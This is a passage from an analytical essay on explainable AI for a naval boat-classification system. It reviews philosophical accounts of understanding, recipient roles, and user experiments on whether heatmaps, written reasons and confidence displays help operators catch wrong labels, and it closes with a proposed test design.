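Other philosophers think that people understand something when they grasp how it depends on other things. Finnur Dellsén, for example, measures understanding by how accurate and comprehensive a person's model of these dependencies is. In the earlier two-cue example, an operator who understands the label in this sense knows that a high score requires both cues. She also knows that a winch can produce the deck shape and that a broken transmitter can cause the missing signal.

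Understanding a classification involves two sets of dependencies, one inside the software and one at sea, and a person may know either without the other. The operator should also know what the label does not depend on. If the classifier ignores a boat's course, for example, a slow loop typical of trawlers is new evidence that she can weigh against the score.

Accounts based on abilities define understanding by what a person can do with such knowledge. Timo Speith and colleagues recommended this approach for explainable AI in 2024, partly because experimenters can test abilities. The operator would understand the label if she could predict what the system would show for an empty deck, check whether the shape is a gun, and cancel the alert when it isn't.

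An operator can meet one of the two accounts of understanding without meeting the other. Suppose one operator can recite every dependency but cannot work out within ninety seconds how a winch would affect the score. She has an accurate model of the dependencies but lacks the ability her task requires. Another operator has learned by rote that hazy-day alerts are usually wrong. He predicts the system's mistakes well until the navy installs a better camera, and then he does not know which of his rules still hold. The ability account is more useful to a navy because an instructor can test both operators at a console. But the test has to include changed conditions, or the second operator will pass it.

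A test of understanding also has to measure the right ability. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), researchers most often test whether people can predict a model's behaviour in new circumstances, while some test how accurate people's mental model of it is. Noticing that the model is wrong is a separate ability. An operator may correctly predict that the system will label a trawler at the quay "armed patrol boat" because she has come to misread the picture in the same way, and so she may not notice the error.

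### Explanations that nobody can follow

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021) that an explanation is still an explanation when it is too complex to follow. They applied familiar philosophical accounts of explanation to neural networks. In one account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular conditions. In another, it means describing the mechanism that caused the event. Neither account limits an explanation's length, and a deduction with ten million steps can still be valid. By this standard, the image of the boat, the classifier's parameters and the rules of arithmetic together explain the score of 0.80.

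A medium-sized image classifier has about 25 million parameters. At one second per parameter, which understates the work, a person would need more than nine months without sleep to follow how it classified one image. Sheh and Monteath (2026) make a similar point in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, a framework that seems to date from about 2018. They write that any program can print the contents of its memory at every step, but that for all except trivial problems the printout is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful.

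*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its interpretability, which requires the explanation to be clear and compact. The printout is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it is not interpretable because it is far from compact.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher seem right about how scientists use the word "explanation", and they do not claim that such explanations are easy to understand. They treat interpretation as a separate activity, in which somebody turns an explanation into one that is easier to understand. Their argument is therefore compatible with the view that understanding depends on the person. On their account, it is risky to draft a rule that merely requires systems to be "explainable", since a supplier could comply by handing over the parameters.

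The parameters are still useful, even though no operator could read a printout of them. An investigator can load them into a computer, run the classifier again without the deck shape and see what happens to the score. The investigator can then explain the result in a sentence that an operator can read.

### Who receives the explanation

Tomsett and colleagues divide the people around a machine learning system into six roles, and one person may have several. One of their examples is a mission to kill or capture someone, in which software helps to recognise the target. Military analysts operate the system, a mission commander decides, and a tribunal may examine the decision afterwards. The roles transfer easily to the harbour:

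| Role | At the harbour | What this person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The supplier's engineers | To improve the system, for example by removing its reliance on the quay |
| Operator | The person at the screen | To query the system properly and pass on useful information |
| Executor | The commander who may order an attack | To make a good decision |
| Decision-subject | The crew of the boat | To know why, and to challenge or avoid the decision |
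| Data-subject | Anyone whose personal data went into the training | To know how the data are used |
| Examiner | Testers before deployment, investigators afterwards | To check the system or reconstruct what happened |

The paper separates explanations of outputs from transparency, by which it means information about a system's workings and training data. It suggests that operators need transparency only if it helps them make good queries, and that an executor who isn't also the operator will rarely benefit from it. This underrates the commander's need for transparency. Knowing that the training pictures contained few local trawlers could easily change her decision, and that information counts as transparency under the paper's definition. She also hears only what the operator tells her, so she won't learn of a doubt that the operator leaves out of a radio message.

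People in these roles can also have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues note that an enemy may want to know how to avoid detection, but do not elaborate. Off the harbour, the navy could tell fishermen that boats without an identification signal look suspicious, so that the fishermen repair their transmitters. Enemy patrol boats could then imitate trawlers by broadcasting a false signal. An explanation that protects civilians may therefore also make the cue less reliable.

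Examiners have the unusual requirement that an explanation generated after an incident should be identical to the one the system would have given at the time. This is feasible for a frozen classifier if somebody has kept a copy. Tomsett and colleagues warn that it could require a lot of resources for a system that keeps learning in use.

Roles alone do not determine what people need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that role-based schemes confuse a person's job with what that person knows. An auditor may want as much detail as the system's creator without being an expert in machine learning. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), a study of industry practice, distinguishes people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use their results. Their needs also varied with the stage of the work, and they decided what counted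 as interpretable partly by negotiating with each other. The people who use the harbour system to help them attack, and the people they attack, are unlikely to take part in such negotiations.

#### One package with several layers

*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) proposes serving all six kinds of recipient with a single package of information, from which each recipient unpacks the parts they need. The package has three layers. Traceability ties the explanation to the model's internal states, so that it is not entirely made up afterwards. Justification relates the inputs to the output in terms that people use. Assurance refers to policies and other background knowledge that should give people confidence in the system's general behavior.

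In one example, software that monitors video from a public market detects what looks like an outbreak of violence. The system then retrieves recent sound recordings and finds rhythmic chanting. Together, the movements and chanting indicate a harmless dance specific to the region. The traceability layer would show which movements triggered the alarm, and the justification layer would give the meaning of the scene, if the software could work it out. The assurance layer would show that the system had considered both harmless and aggressive explanations.

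In the version that Preece and Cerutti consider, the software cannot identify the dance, but an experienced person recognises it. None of the layers contains that person's knowledge of local customs. The system helps by presenting the movements and the chanting to somebody who can interpret them.

The operator also has to know which layer to open. Suppose she opens only the justification layer, which lists a deck gun and a missing signal, while the traceability layer contains a heatmap with the quay in red. She would miss the warning in the heatmap. Software could compare the layers and alert her when they disagree, which would be more useful than having her choose among three layers.

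### What kind of explanation to ask for

Sheh and Monteath classify explanations by what they contain instead of by who receives them. A buyer can use their three dimensions to write a specification. The examples are invented for the harbour system.

| Dimension | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Source: where the information comes from | Introspective: the points that a readable scoring rule added up | Post-hoc: a reason that a separate program inferred from the classifier's inputs and outputs |
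| Depth: how far back the account goes | Attribute: the deck shape raised the score | Model: it did so because most of the patrol boats in training had deck guns and few pictures showed winches |
| Scope: how many cases it covers | Justification: why this boat received this label | Teaching: how the system tells patrol boats from trawlers in general |

They further divide attribute explanations into those that only identify the cues, as heatmaps do, and those that show how the system used them, as a decision tree does.

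Sheh and Monteath argue for model depth using the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heatmap shows which part of the turtle misled the system. An explanation that goes back to the training data may also suggest where else the system will make the same mistake. They think researchers have largely neglected both this kind of explanation and teaching explanations.

They would accept a post-hoc source for a service robot, and would even prefer an explanation the user is likely to accept over a true one, as long as it plausibly fits the robot's behaviour. For investigations and legal compliance, they demand an introspective source and model depth. The harbour operator fits neither case, because she has no more time than the robot's user, but a mistake could be as serious as anything an investigator deals with.

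However, the operator does not need everything at once. Her instruction before the first watch can cover the training data and the system's general behaviour, leaving only this boat's label to explain on the night. The display should also state where the explanation came from, because users often cannot tell whether an explanation is introspective.

#### Predictability and understandability

Holland Michel (2020) treats predictability and understandability as separate characteristics in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). According to the report, AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. Holland Michel also asks what level of each characteristic is appropriate in a given instance of use, and how to ensure that a system reaches it.

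Understandability and predictability are separate characteristics, so a requirement for one does not ensure the other. A simple points rule is easy to understand, but if it depends on a receiver that drops messages at random, nobody can predict its next label. A neural network that has behaved consistently on thousands of boats in clear weather is fairly predictable in those conditions, although nobody may understand how it works. Predictability alone may be enough when a label is only used to send a drone, but not when it goes to a commander who may fire.

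UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), the press statement that accompanied the report, acknowledged that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce such levels. Testing operators' abilities would partly address this. For example, a navy could require that nine in ten operators correctly say what the system would do if a given cue were false, though it would still have to decide whether nine in ten is enough.

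### Knowing boats, the system or machine learning

"Expertise" here can mean knowledge of the target domain, of machine learning or of the particular system. A petty officer who has spent twenty years on this coast knows what the winches on local trawlers look like, but she may misread a score of 0.80 as an 80 per cent chance. A data scientist knows why the score is misleading where patrol boats are rare, but he can't tell a winch from a gun mount. Someone who has worked with this classifier for a year, like the handlers Wood proposes, knows that it flags trawlers in haze, even if she knows little about neural networks.

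The same explanation means different things to the data scientist and the petty officer. When shown the earlier display of similar training pictures, all of large grey vessels in another climate, the data scientist will suspect that the classifier is working outside the conditions it was trained for. The petty officer will notice that none of the vessels looks like a local boat, but may not realise that this makes the score less reliable. A sentence under the pictures could tell her this, but a note that short could not teach the data scientist to recognise winches.

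This view favours choosing operators who know the domain and training them on the system, teaching them only the few points about machine learning that affect how they read the display. A watch could also pair a petty officer with a data scientist, so that together they understand a label that neither would understand alone. They would need time to talk and enough shared vocabulary to notice when they disagree.

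### Experiments on complexity

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four of the best-known experiments in this field, with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up weighted facts about each flat.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who all saw eight facts about each flat. Four groups also had the help of a model that predicted the price. The model used either two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or all eight, and the screen either showed its weights or hid them. All four groups saw the same predictions for the ordinary flats. A fifth group had no model. Participants with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

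People who saw the two-fact model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, which is a common test of understanding. But on ordinary flats, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model with hidden weights followed theirs. Everyone would have done better, on average, by adopting their model's predictions.

The researchers also included a made-up flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its prediction by $700,000, which was far too much. Participants who could see the weights had the information needed to find this error, but they corrected it less than those who could not see them. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices reduced to a tenth, gave the same result.

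The third experiment had 1,000 participants, who estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards a model's estimate. An operator who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a boat is armed, sees a figure of 80 per cent and settles on 55 has moved 25 of the 50 points, so her weight of advice is one half. The measure does not show whether she should have moved. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simplest visible model and the most complex hidden one. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting the errors.

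The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd flat, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the error when there was no message, but made no significant difference when there was one.

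This suggests that the harbour operator should classify the boat before she sees the label, and that the display should warn her about unusual boats. But classifying every boat first uses up the time that the software was supposed to save. The warnings in the experiment also came from researchers who had designed the odd flats themselves. A navy would need a second program to detect unusual boats, and it would miss some of them. The experiments used lay people and simple sums, and involved no danger, so they cannot show how large the effect would be on a naval watch.

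#### Length, new terms and what-if questions

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) examined what makes an explanation hard to use. They recruited 900 people for six experiments but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions. Participants were given written rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, about whom they could have no prior knowledge. They used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing the alien's circumstances would change whether a recommendation was right.

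Each extra line of rules added about one second to the response time, and each newly defined concept added about six. People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules repeated a combination of conditions in full than when the rules used a defined name for it. A display that introduces the term "hostile profile" may therefore be slower to use than one that repeats "gun-like shape and no signal", even though it looks tidier.

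The what-if questions took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than the prediction questions and produced more mistakes, although the complete rules were on the screen. An operator who wonders whether the label would stay the same if the gun were a winch is asking a what-if question. It seems better for the software to calculate the answer and show it to her than to give her the rules and let her work it out.

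Lage and colleagues found that more complex explanations did not significantly reduce accuracy. They attribute this to their instructions, which put accuracy before speed, so participants took longer when the explanations were harder. An operator with ninety seconds may not have that extra time. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, 1,000 participants ran simple models by hand or predicted the effect of small changes to the inputs, and they made more mistakes as the number of operations increased.

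Shorter explanations are not always better, though. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate idea of how a recommendation system worked. The extra minutes a complete explanation takes may be worthwhile in a classroom but not for an operator on watch.

### Experiments on experience with AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether knowing more about AI leads people to rely on it more sensibly. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

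The researchers expected reliance on AI to follow a curve as knowledge of it increased. People who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would overestimate both their knowledge and the machine, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserves. The results broadly matched. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the algorithm, while over-reliance appeared at low levels of knowledge and levelled off at the highest. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and whether the adviser was described as more or less competent also affected people's answers.

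If the curve holds for operators, a one-day introduction to AI could do harm by moving them from distrust to overconfidence. But the survey can't show that a short course would have this effect, because it trained no one and only compared people who already differed in what they knew. It also combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single measure of background.

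Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but newer evidence suggests they may. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 West Point cadets, who were given the same task in May 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. It reports that the cadets were less prone to misjudge the advice and that their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

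The result could have been the opposite, because officers are under pressure to decide quickly, know their own limits and often lack technical training, all of which might make them defer to a machine. But cadets expect to use such systems in combat, and West Point teaches them about AI. Kahn and colleagues think this education probably helped, but say they cannot prove it.

Several other explanations are possible. West Point selects its students, and only 236 of the 529 the researchers contacted completed the survey. The two groups also answered at different times. Horowitz and Kahn had published the public's results by June 2023, and by May 2025 many more people had used AI systems and seen them make mistakes. A civilian group surveyed in 2025 might also have done better.

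Both surveys varied the adviser but not the explanation that came with the advice. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish, far too little time to learn how a particular system behaves. The comparison therefore does not show whether a general education in AI protects an operator as well as months of work with the classifier she will use.

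## Whether explanations help people catch wrong classifications

All four views assume that the right information helps an operator tell correct labels from wrong ones, and experiments can test whether it does. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017) describes the operator's job as evaluating the software's recommendations, knowing when to reject a wrong one, and diagnosing problems. An explanation helps if it leads people to accept more correct labels, reject more wrong ones, or decide equally well in less time. Many studies of explanations measure something else, such as whether people like them.

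### What a study can measure

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) separates several ways to measure whether an explanation succeeds. Independent judges can rate the explanation's clarity and precision. Users can rate their satisfaction, meaning how well they feel they understand the system. Researchers can then test how well users actually understand it, whether they trust and rely on it to the right degree, and how well the person and the software perform together.

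Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations should give users a better idea of how the system works, which should lead to appropriate trust and better performance. But any of these steps can fail. An operator may be satisfied with a clear explanation that mentions a gun barrel that isn't there. Or she may understand that the classifier confuses winches with gun mounts and still be unable to tell which of the two is on a particular ship's deck.

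Users' satisfaction with an explanation can differ greatly from their ability to catch wrong classifications. Hoffman and colleagues developed a satisfaction questionnaire and asked 35 people at a DARPA-sponsored meeting of explainable AI researchers which questions it should contain. One item states that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool. A user could agree completely with that statement and then accept every wrong label. In a small trial, eight volunteers gave good explanations of things such as cruise control an average of 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some mistakes, so the trial does not show how users would rate a detailed, fluent explanation that is false.

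Designers often want explanations to achieve several aims at once. *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019) describes an interface that explains a pedestrian detector through a causal model, so that people can "understand, trust, and correctly interpret" its output. Evidence that people trust the output more would not show that they understand it or interpret it correctly, and more trust could do harm if the detector were often wrong. The field also has no standard measure of explainability. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys 100 articles and groups the ways researchers have measured explainability with users into six categories.

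#### Why accuracy needs two figures

Even decision accuracy can be misleading if a study reports it as a single number. Suppose an operator judges 100 labels, 80 of them correct, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Label alone | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 80 |

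Her accuracy has risen from 76 to 80 per cent, but she now catches a third as many errors. The explanation has mainly made her agree more often, which raises her accuracy as long as most labels are right. In the earlier harbour test, only about half of the flags were right. If she accepted and rejected labels at the same rates there, the explanation would lower her accuracy from 70 per cent to about 58.

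Psychologists separate these effects with a measure from signal detection theory called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(share of right labels accepted) − z(share of wrong labels accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An operator who accepts right and wrong labels at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. In the example, d′ falls from about 1.1 to 0.8, so the operator has become worse at telling right labels from wrong ones, even though she makes more correct decisions. When accepting a wrong label can lead to an attack on fishermen, the second row of the table matters more than the third.

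#### What to compare the explanation with

An experiment also needs a group that sees the label without the explanation. Otherwise, if people given both do better than people working unaided, the label alone may account for the improvement. Romy Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024) reports that, in a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, people given advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, but no better than people given the advice alone.

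A study still needs an unaided group to show whether the software is worth having. It also needs to measure the software's accuracy by itself. If the classifier alone is right more often than the classifier and operator together, the operator is on balance making the results worse, although a navy might still want her there for the errors she does catch.

### Sixty-eight studies of heatmaps

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency heatmaps that measured what people did, such as how accurately they classified images. She left out ratings of trust or clarity. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They don't measure the size of the effects, and Müller warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

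The task people did with the heatmaps explains more of the variation. In some studies they judged the classifier, for example by predicting its output or working out whether it had a fault, and in others they judged the image, as an operator does.

#### Judging the classifier

Heatmaps were most consistently useful for showing that a classifier relied on the wrong thing. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale and more likely to recommend a sound one, though they did not reject the biased one outright. The maps helped when the classifier had learned an accidental association, like the harbour system's reliance on the naval quay, but not when the training pictures had wrong labels or the new images were unlike the training data. In those cases people tended to ignore the maps and go by the label.

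Müller uses three experiments by Colin and colleagues to show how much the details matter. In all three, people had to predict a classifier's output. Heatmaps helped them notice a bias and learn which features the classifier used to distinguish two similar kinds of leaf, but did not help them understand why it kept confusing two classes that look alike. Müller thinks this was probably because the maps looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong. The harbour system makes this type of error when it mistakes a winch for a gun mount, since the map would highlight the foredeck in either case.

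#### Judging the image

Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps helped people classify images themselves. Heatmaps made no difference when people matched everyday objects to labels or estimated the age of a face. They had no overall effect when people classified very similar bird species or dog breeds, and in one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues they made people worse at classifying images altered to fool the classifier. The studies that reported a benefit compared people's performance with heatmaps to random guessing or to performance with randomly chosen parts of the image.

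Experts did little better. Heatmaps usually did not help medical specialists read medical images. A study by Richard and colleagues, the closest to naval work in the review, found that heatmaps did not make experts more accurate at classifying mines in sonar images either.

The most worrying pattern is that heatmaps helped people judge the image only when the classifier was right, though they generally helped people judge the classifier when it was wrong. In a medical study by Sayres and colleagues, heatmaps made doctors more accurate when disease was present but led them to see disease in normal images. Similarly, a heatmap over a trawler's deck could lead an operator to mistake the boat for a military vessel by drawing attention to the one part that looks military.

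Several other results in the review suggest that people take the map itself as a sign that the classifier knows what it is doing:

- When a map highlights an informative part of the image, people tend to infer that the label is right.
- Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed maps could increase agreement with the classifier whether or not it was correct.
- Chu and colleagues distorted the maps in the task of estimating ages, and people did no worse with the distorted ones.
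- In a study by Cau and colleagues, people with heatmaps agreed more often with the classifier when it was unsure and less often when it was confident.

The last result is the reverse of what an operator should do.

Müller deliberately accepted studies with weak methods, and only 36 of the 68 reported any statistical analysis. Most used laypeople and ordinary photographs. She also had to exclude experiments on detecting targets, the task in which knowing where to look should matter most, because they had not separated the heatmap's benefit from the classifier's. The review therefore leaves open whether a heatmap would help an operator find a small boat in a wide stretch of sea. The results are discouraging about whether it would help the operator identify the boat after finding it. They give much better support to Wood's suggestion that engineers should use explanations before deployment.

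### A reason for suspecting a ship

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested a written reason instead of a heatmap, in a task that has much in common with the harbour. The data came from 126 people recruited online, who each steered a ship on a simplified radar screen that showed six others. One of the six was hostile, and either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. The other five followed their own plans. Each ship departed from its plan on about a quarter of its moves, so participants had to watch for a while before they could be sure. They could make up to 35 moves before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour.

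Participants did the first eight trials and the last two unaided. In the 16 trials between, software highlighted the ship it rated most likely to be hostile, and half of the participants also saw a reason, for example that ship 2 had shadowed theirs on 13 of the previous 15 moves. The design therefore allowed comparisons between the accuracy of people working alone, people shown the highlight, people shown the highlight and a reason, and the software itself.

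The highlight helped a lot. Accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to 75, and participants needed about 16 moves per trial instead of 20. The reason added almost nothing:

| | Highlight only | Highlight and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Agreement with the aid on all trials | 86% | 88% |
| Agreement with the aid when it was wrong | 68% | 74% |

Only the difference in trust, not the difference in accuracy, was statistically significant. A researcher who had measured only trust might have concluded that the reasons worked.

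The software was right on 87 per cent of trials, so participants would have done better by always following it. The published averages allow a rough estimate of what they did in every 100 trials. They followed the software on about 87, including about nine (71 per cent) of the 13 on which it was wrong. They therefore followed correct advice about 78 times and rejected it about nine times. They rejected wrong advice only about four times, so when they overruled the software, it was more than twice as likely to be right as wrong.

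However, the evidence on wrong advice is thin. Each participant had 16 aided trials, and with an error rate of 13 per cent, saw only about two wrong highlights. The rise in agreement from 68 to 74 per cent could be due to chance, and the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size or a modest one in the opposite direction.

#### Why the reason made no difference

Participants did read the reason, at least at first. They took 2.3 seconds on the move when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the previous move. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering the movements of six ships left participants little capacity to use the reason. They also point out that when participants chose the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time, with or without the reason. Once the highlight had shown them where to look, they could see what the ship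 was doing.

Another possible explanation is that the message described only the ship the software had already chosen. When the software was wrong, the truly hostile ship might have had almost as high a count, say 12 moves out of 15, but the message did not show this. A line about the second most suspicious ship would have shown participants how close the decision was. A display of grounds ought to include this kind of contrary evidence, but the experiment did not test the effect of including it.

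### Choosing between two vehicles

In another military-style task, explanations did improve decisions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students had to pick the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The choice depended on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The screen showed how much weight each factor carried and which conditions, such as rain, affected it. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle.

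For half of the missions, the display showed only how the software had assessed the importance of the three factors. For the other half, it also showed how the software had made its calculations and how the conditions would affect each vehicle. With the fuller display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the software more.

Earlier experiments with similar tasks are less reassuring about whether people catch errors. Two by Tatasciore and colleagues, which the study cites, also found that people became better at telling right advice from wrong, but mostly because they accepted right advice more often. People also became more inclined to agree with advice in general. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, fuller explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. The results were more favourable in the experiment by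 Mercado and colleagues that the National Academies cite, where people improved by similar amounts at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

#### Confidence without reasons

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also bears on Wood's view that operators need reasons less than they need to know when a system fails. About half of the students saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. Seeing the confidence level made no overall difference to how well they used the advice, although they did pay attention to it. When the software was less confident, they took longer and rejected more wrong advice, but also more right advice.

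Suppose, for example, that the software is right 60 per cent of the time when its confidence is low. If people respond by rejecting ten more of these recommendations at random, they will on average correct four mistakes and make six new ones. Low confidence is useful for deciding which recommendations to check more closely, but people may reject them instead. In an older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing, pilots who were shown the software's confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many reported that they simply disagreed with the software whenever its confidence was low.

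This is only weak evidence against Wood. Two levels of confidence are much less informative than a record of how often a system has failed in haze, and the students had no time to get to know the software, whereas Wood's handlers would.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People could use the explanation to check the advice more easily in the vehicle task than in the ship task. In the vehicle task, everything needed for the right answer was on the screen, and the fuller display included part of the arithmetic already worked out. In the ship task, the evidence was past movements that were no longer visible, so participants could not check the total given in the reason by counting again.

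Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the software's answer. Müller thinks her results support this, since a heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence but usually not whether the evidence is any good. In all the experiments she reviewed that combined heatmaps with information about what the classifier had detected, such as similar pictures from its training data, the combination was more useful than the heatmap alone. An operator who sees the highlighted deck shape next to the gun mounts it supposedly resembles can compare them. However, those experiments used the plain heatmap as their baseline, so they do not show how the combination compares with no explanation.

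On this account, people who accept wrong labels may be saving effort. If checking takes a minute and the label is usually right, skipping it is often sensible. An explanation should make people check more often if it cuts the check to ten seconds, but not if it takes a minute to read.

An explanation can make a classification faster to check, but it can also lead the operator to miss errors. In a hypothetical harbour watch, the system labels 60 boats as armed, and 30 of these labels are wrong. Inspecting the full camera picture takes 60 seconds per boat and reveals every wrong label. If an explanation points to the deck shape, the operator can check the deck in ten seconds, but this reveals only 20 of the 30 errors. The evidence of the other ten is elsewhere in the picture, such as a net over the stern.

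| Time for checking | Errors found by full inspection | Errors found by looking only at the deck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 5 | 20 |
| 60 minutes | 30 | 20 |

The explanation quadruples the number of errors she finds in ten minutes. If she has an hour, she does worse with the explanation than without it if she stops looking after checking the deck. People seem inclined to stop there. In a chess experiment by Puri and colleagues, players overlooked important information that the heatmap did not highlight, and older research on visual inspection found that people miss targets outside the highlighted area. A display that also lists contrary evidence would reduce this danger, but it would take longer to read.

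Only ten of Müller's 68 heatmap studies measured how long people took, and in several of those ten the heatmaps slowed people down. A supplier who claims that an explanation makes checking faster should therefore have to show how many seconds it saves and which errors people still miss.

#### Reasons in fluent prose

The same test is useful for reasons written by language models. Patton's message came from a count, so it was always accurate about the moves, but a language model may write that a boat has a gun on its foredeck when the picture shows a winch. An operator who treats that sentence as a claim and looks at the foredeck can check the label with less effort. The sentence is harmful if the operator treats it as a second opinion, because it comes from the same model as the label and adds no independent evidence.

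The prediction tests by Mayne and colleagues and others do not show which of these is more common, because predicting what a model will do is a different ability from noticing its mistakes. An operator would be worst off with a picture too hazy to check and a paragraph that describes it in confident detail, because they would have only the paragraph to go on.

### From volunteers to trained operators

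Most of this evidence comes from people who are not naval operators. At least 42 of Müller's 68 studies used laypeople, and only six used specialists in the subject of the images. The ship task took participants about 45 minutes, and they knew that every trial contained exactly one hostile ship. An operator may watch for weeks without seeing a hostile ship, which would probably make her slower to believe an alert and less practised at judging alerts.

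Some findings should carry over to naval operators better than others. Trust can rise without any improvement in decisions, and there is no obvious reason why this should be true only of volunteers. Expertise did not make heatmaps useful to the sonar specialists or stop doctors from finding disease in healthy patients, so it would be unwise to assume that naval training gives better protection. Effect sizes should carry over less well, and a 6-point difference among online participants is no guide to the difference on a ship.

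Training could make explanations more or less useful. An experienced operator knows what local trawlers look like, so an explanation that directs her to the deck may help her find an error faster. But she may also need the explanation less, because she would have looked there anyway. Trials with fighter pilots suggest that they classify more targets correctly when a display shows the sensor readings next to past values for the suggested class, although they take longer than with a text description and no suggestion. This fits the idea that explanations help when people can compare them with something.

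The results under time pressure are also hard to extrapolate to combat. The students with 25 seconds per mission benefited from a fuller explanation, which counts against Wood's claim that explanations in combat will be either too short or too long to be useful. But they saw the same layout 100 times. An operator who sees an unfamiliar kind of explanation during an alert would need much longer to find what she wants.

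### An experiment that would settle more of it

A navy could test the competing views by showing the same recordings of boats to operators who already stand such watches. Each operator would use one of six displays.

| Display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| No software | Camera picture, radar track and receiver |
| Label | The same, plus "armed patrol boat" and 0.80 |
| Label and grounds | Evidence for and against, with its source and age, and what is missing |
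| Label and model account | Heatmap, and the score without each cue |
| Label and track record | How often such labels have been right at this range and in this haze |
| Label and filler | A sentence of similar length with no specific content, such as "features consistent with the category" |

The filler sentence serves as a placebo. If it made people more likely to accept both right and wrong labels, and did so as much as the real explanations did, the benefit of those explanations would come from persuading people to accept the label.

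The wrong labels should be errors that the classifier really made, because researchers who invent errors tend to invent obvious ones. They should include several types: a winch mistaken for a gun, a label based on the quay, a decoy, and a kind of vessel missing from the training pictures. Each display might work for some types and fail for others. A heatmap could reveal that the classifier relied on the quay but not help people catch the winch error, and a track record from before the decoys appeared would give false reassurance about them. Participants should have ninety seconds for half of the boats and several minutes for the rest. They should also be able to make a radio call or use a drone, with realistic delays.

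For each display, the researchers would report the share of correct labels accepted, the share of wrong labels rejected, and the time taken. The unaided group has no labels to accept or reject, so they would compare how often it identified the same boats correctly. They would also record the accuracy of the classifier alone.

Such a test needs many more wrong labels than the two or so per person in the ship task. Comparing two displays takes about 170 judgements of wrong labels per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 55 per cent in the share that operators reject. If each operator judges 100 boats, ten of them wrongly labelled, that is 17 operators per display, but the real number would be closer to 30 because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. Testing six displays would therefore take about 180 operators, which an alliance could supply more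 easily than a small navy.

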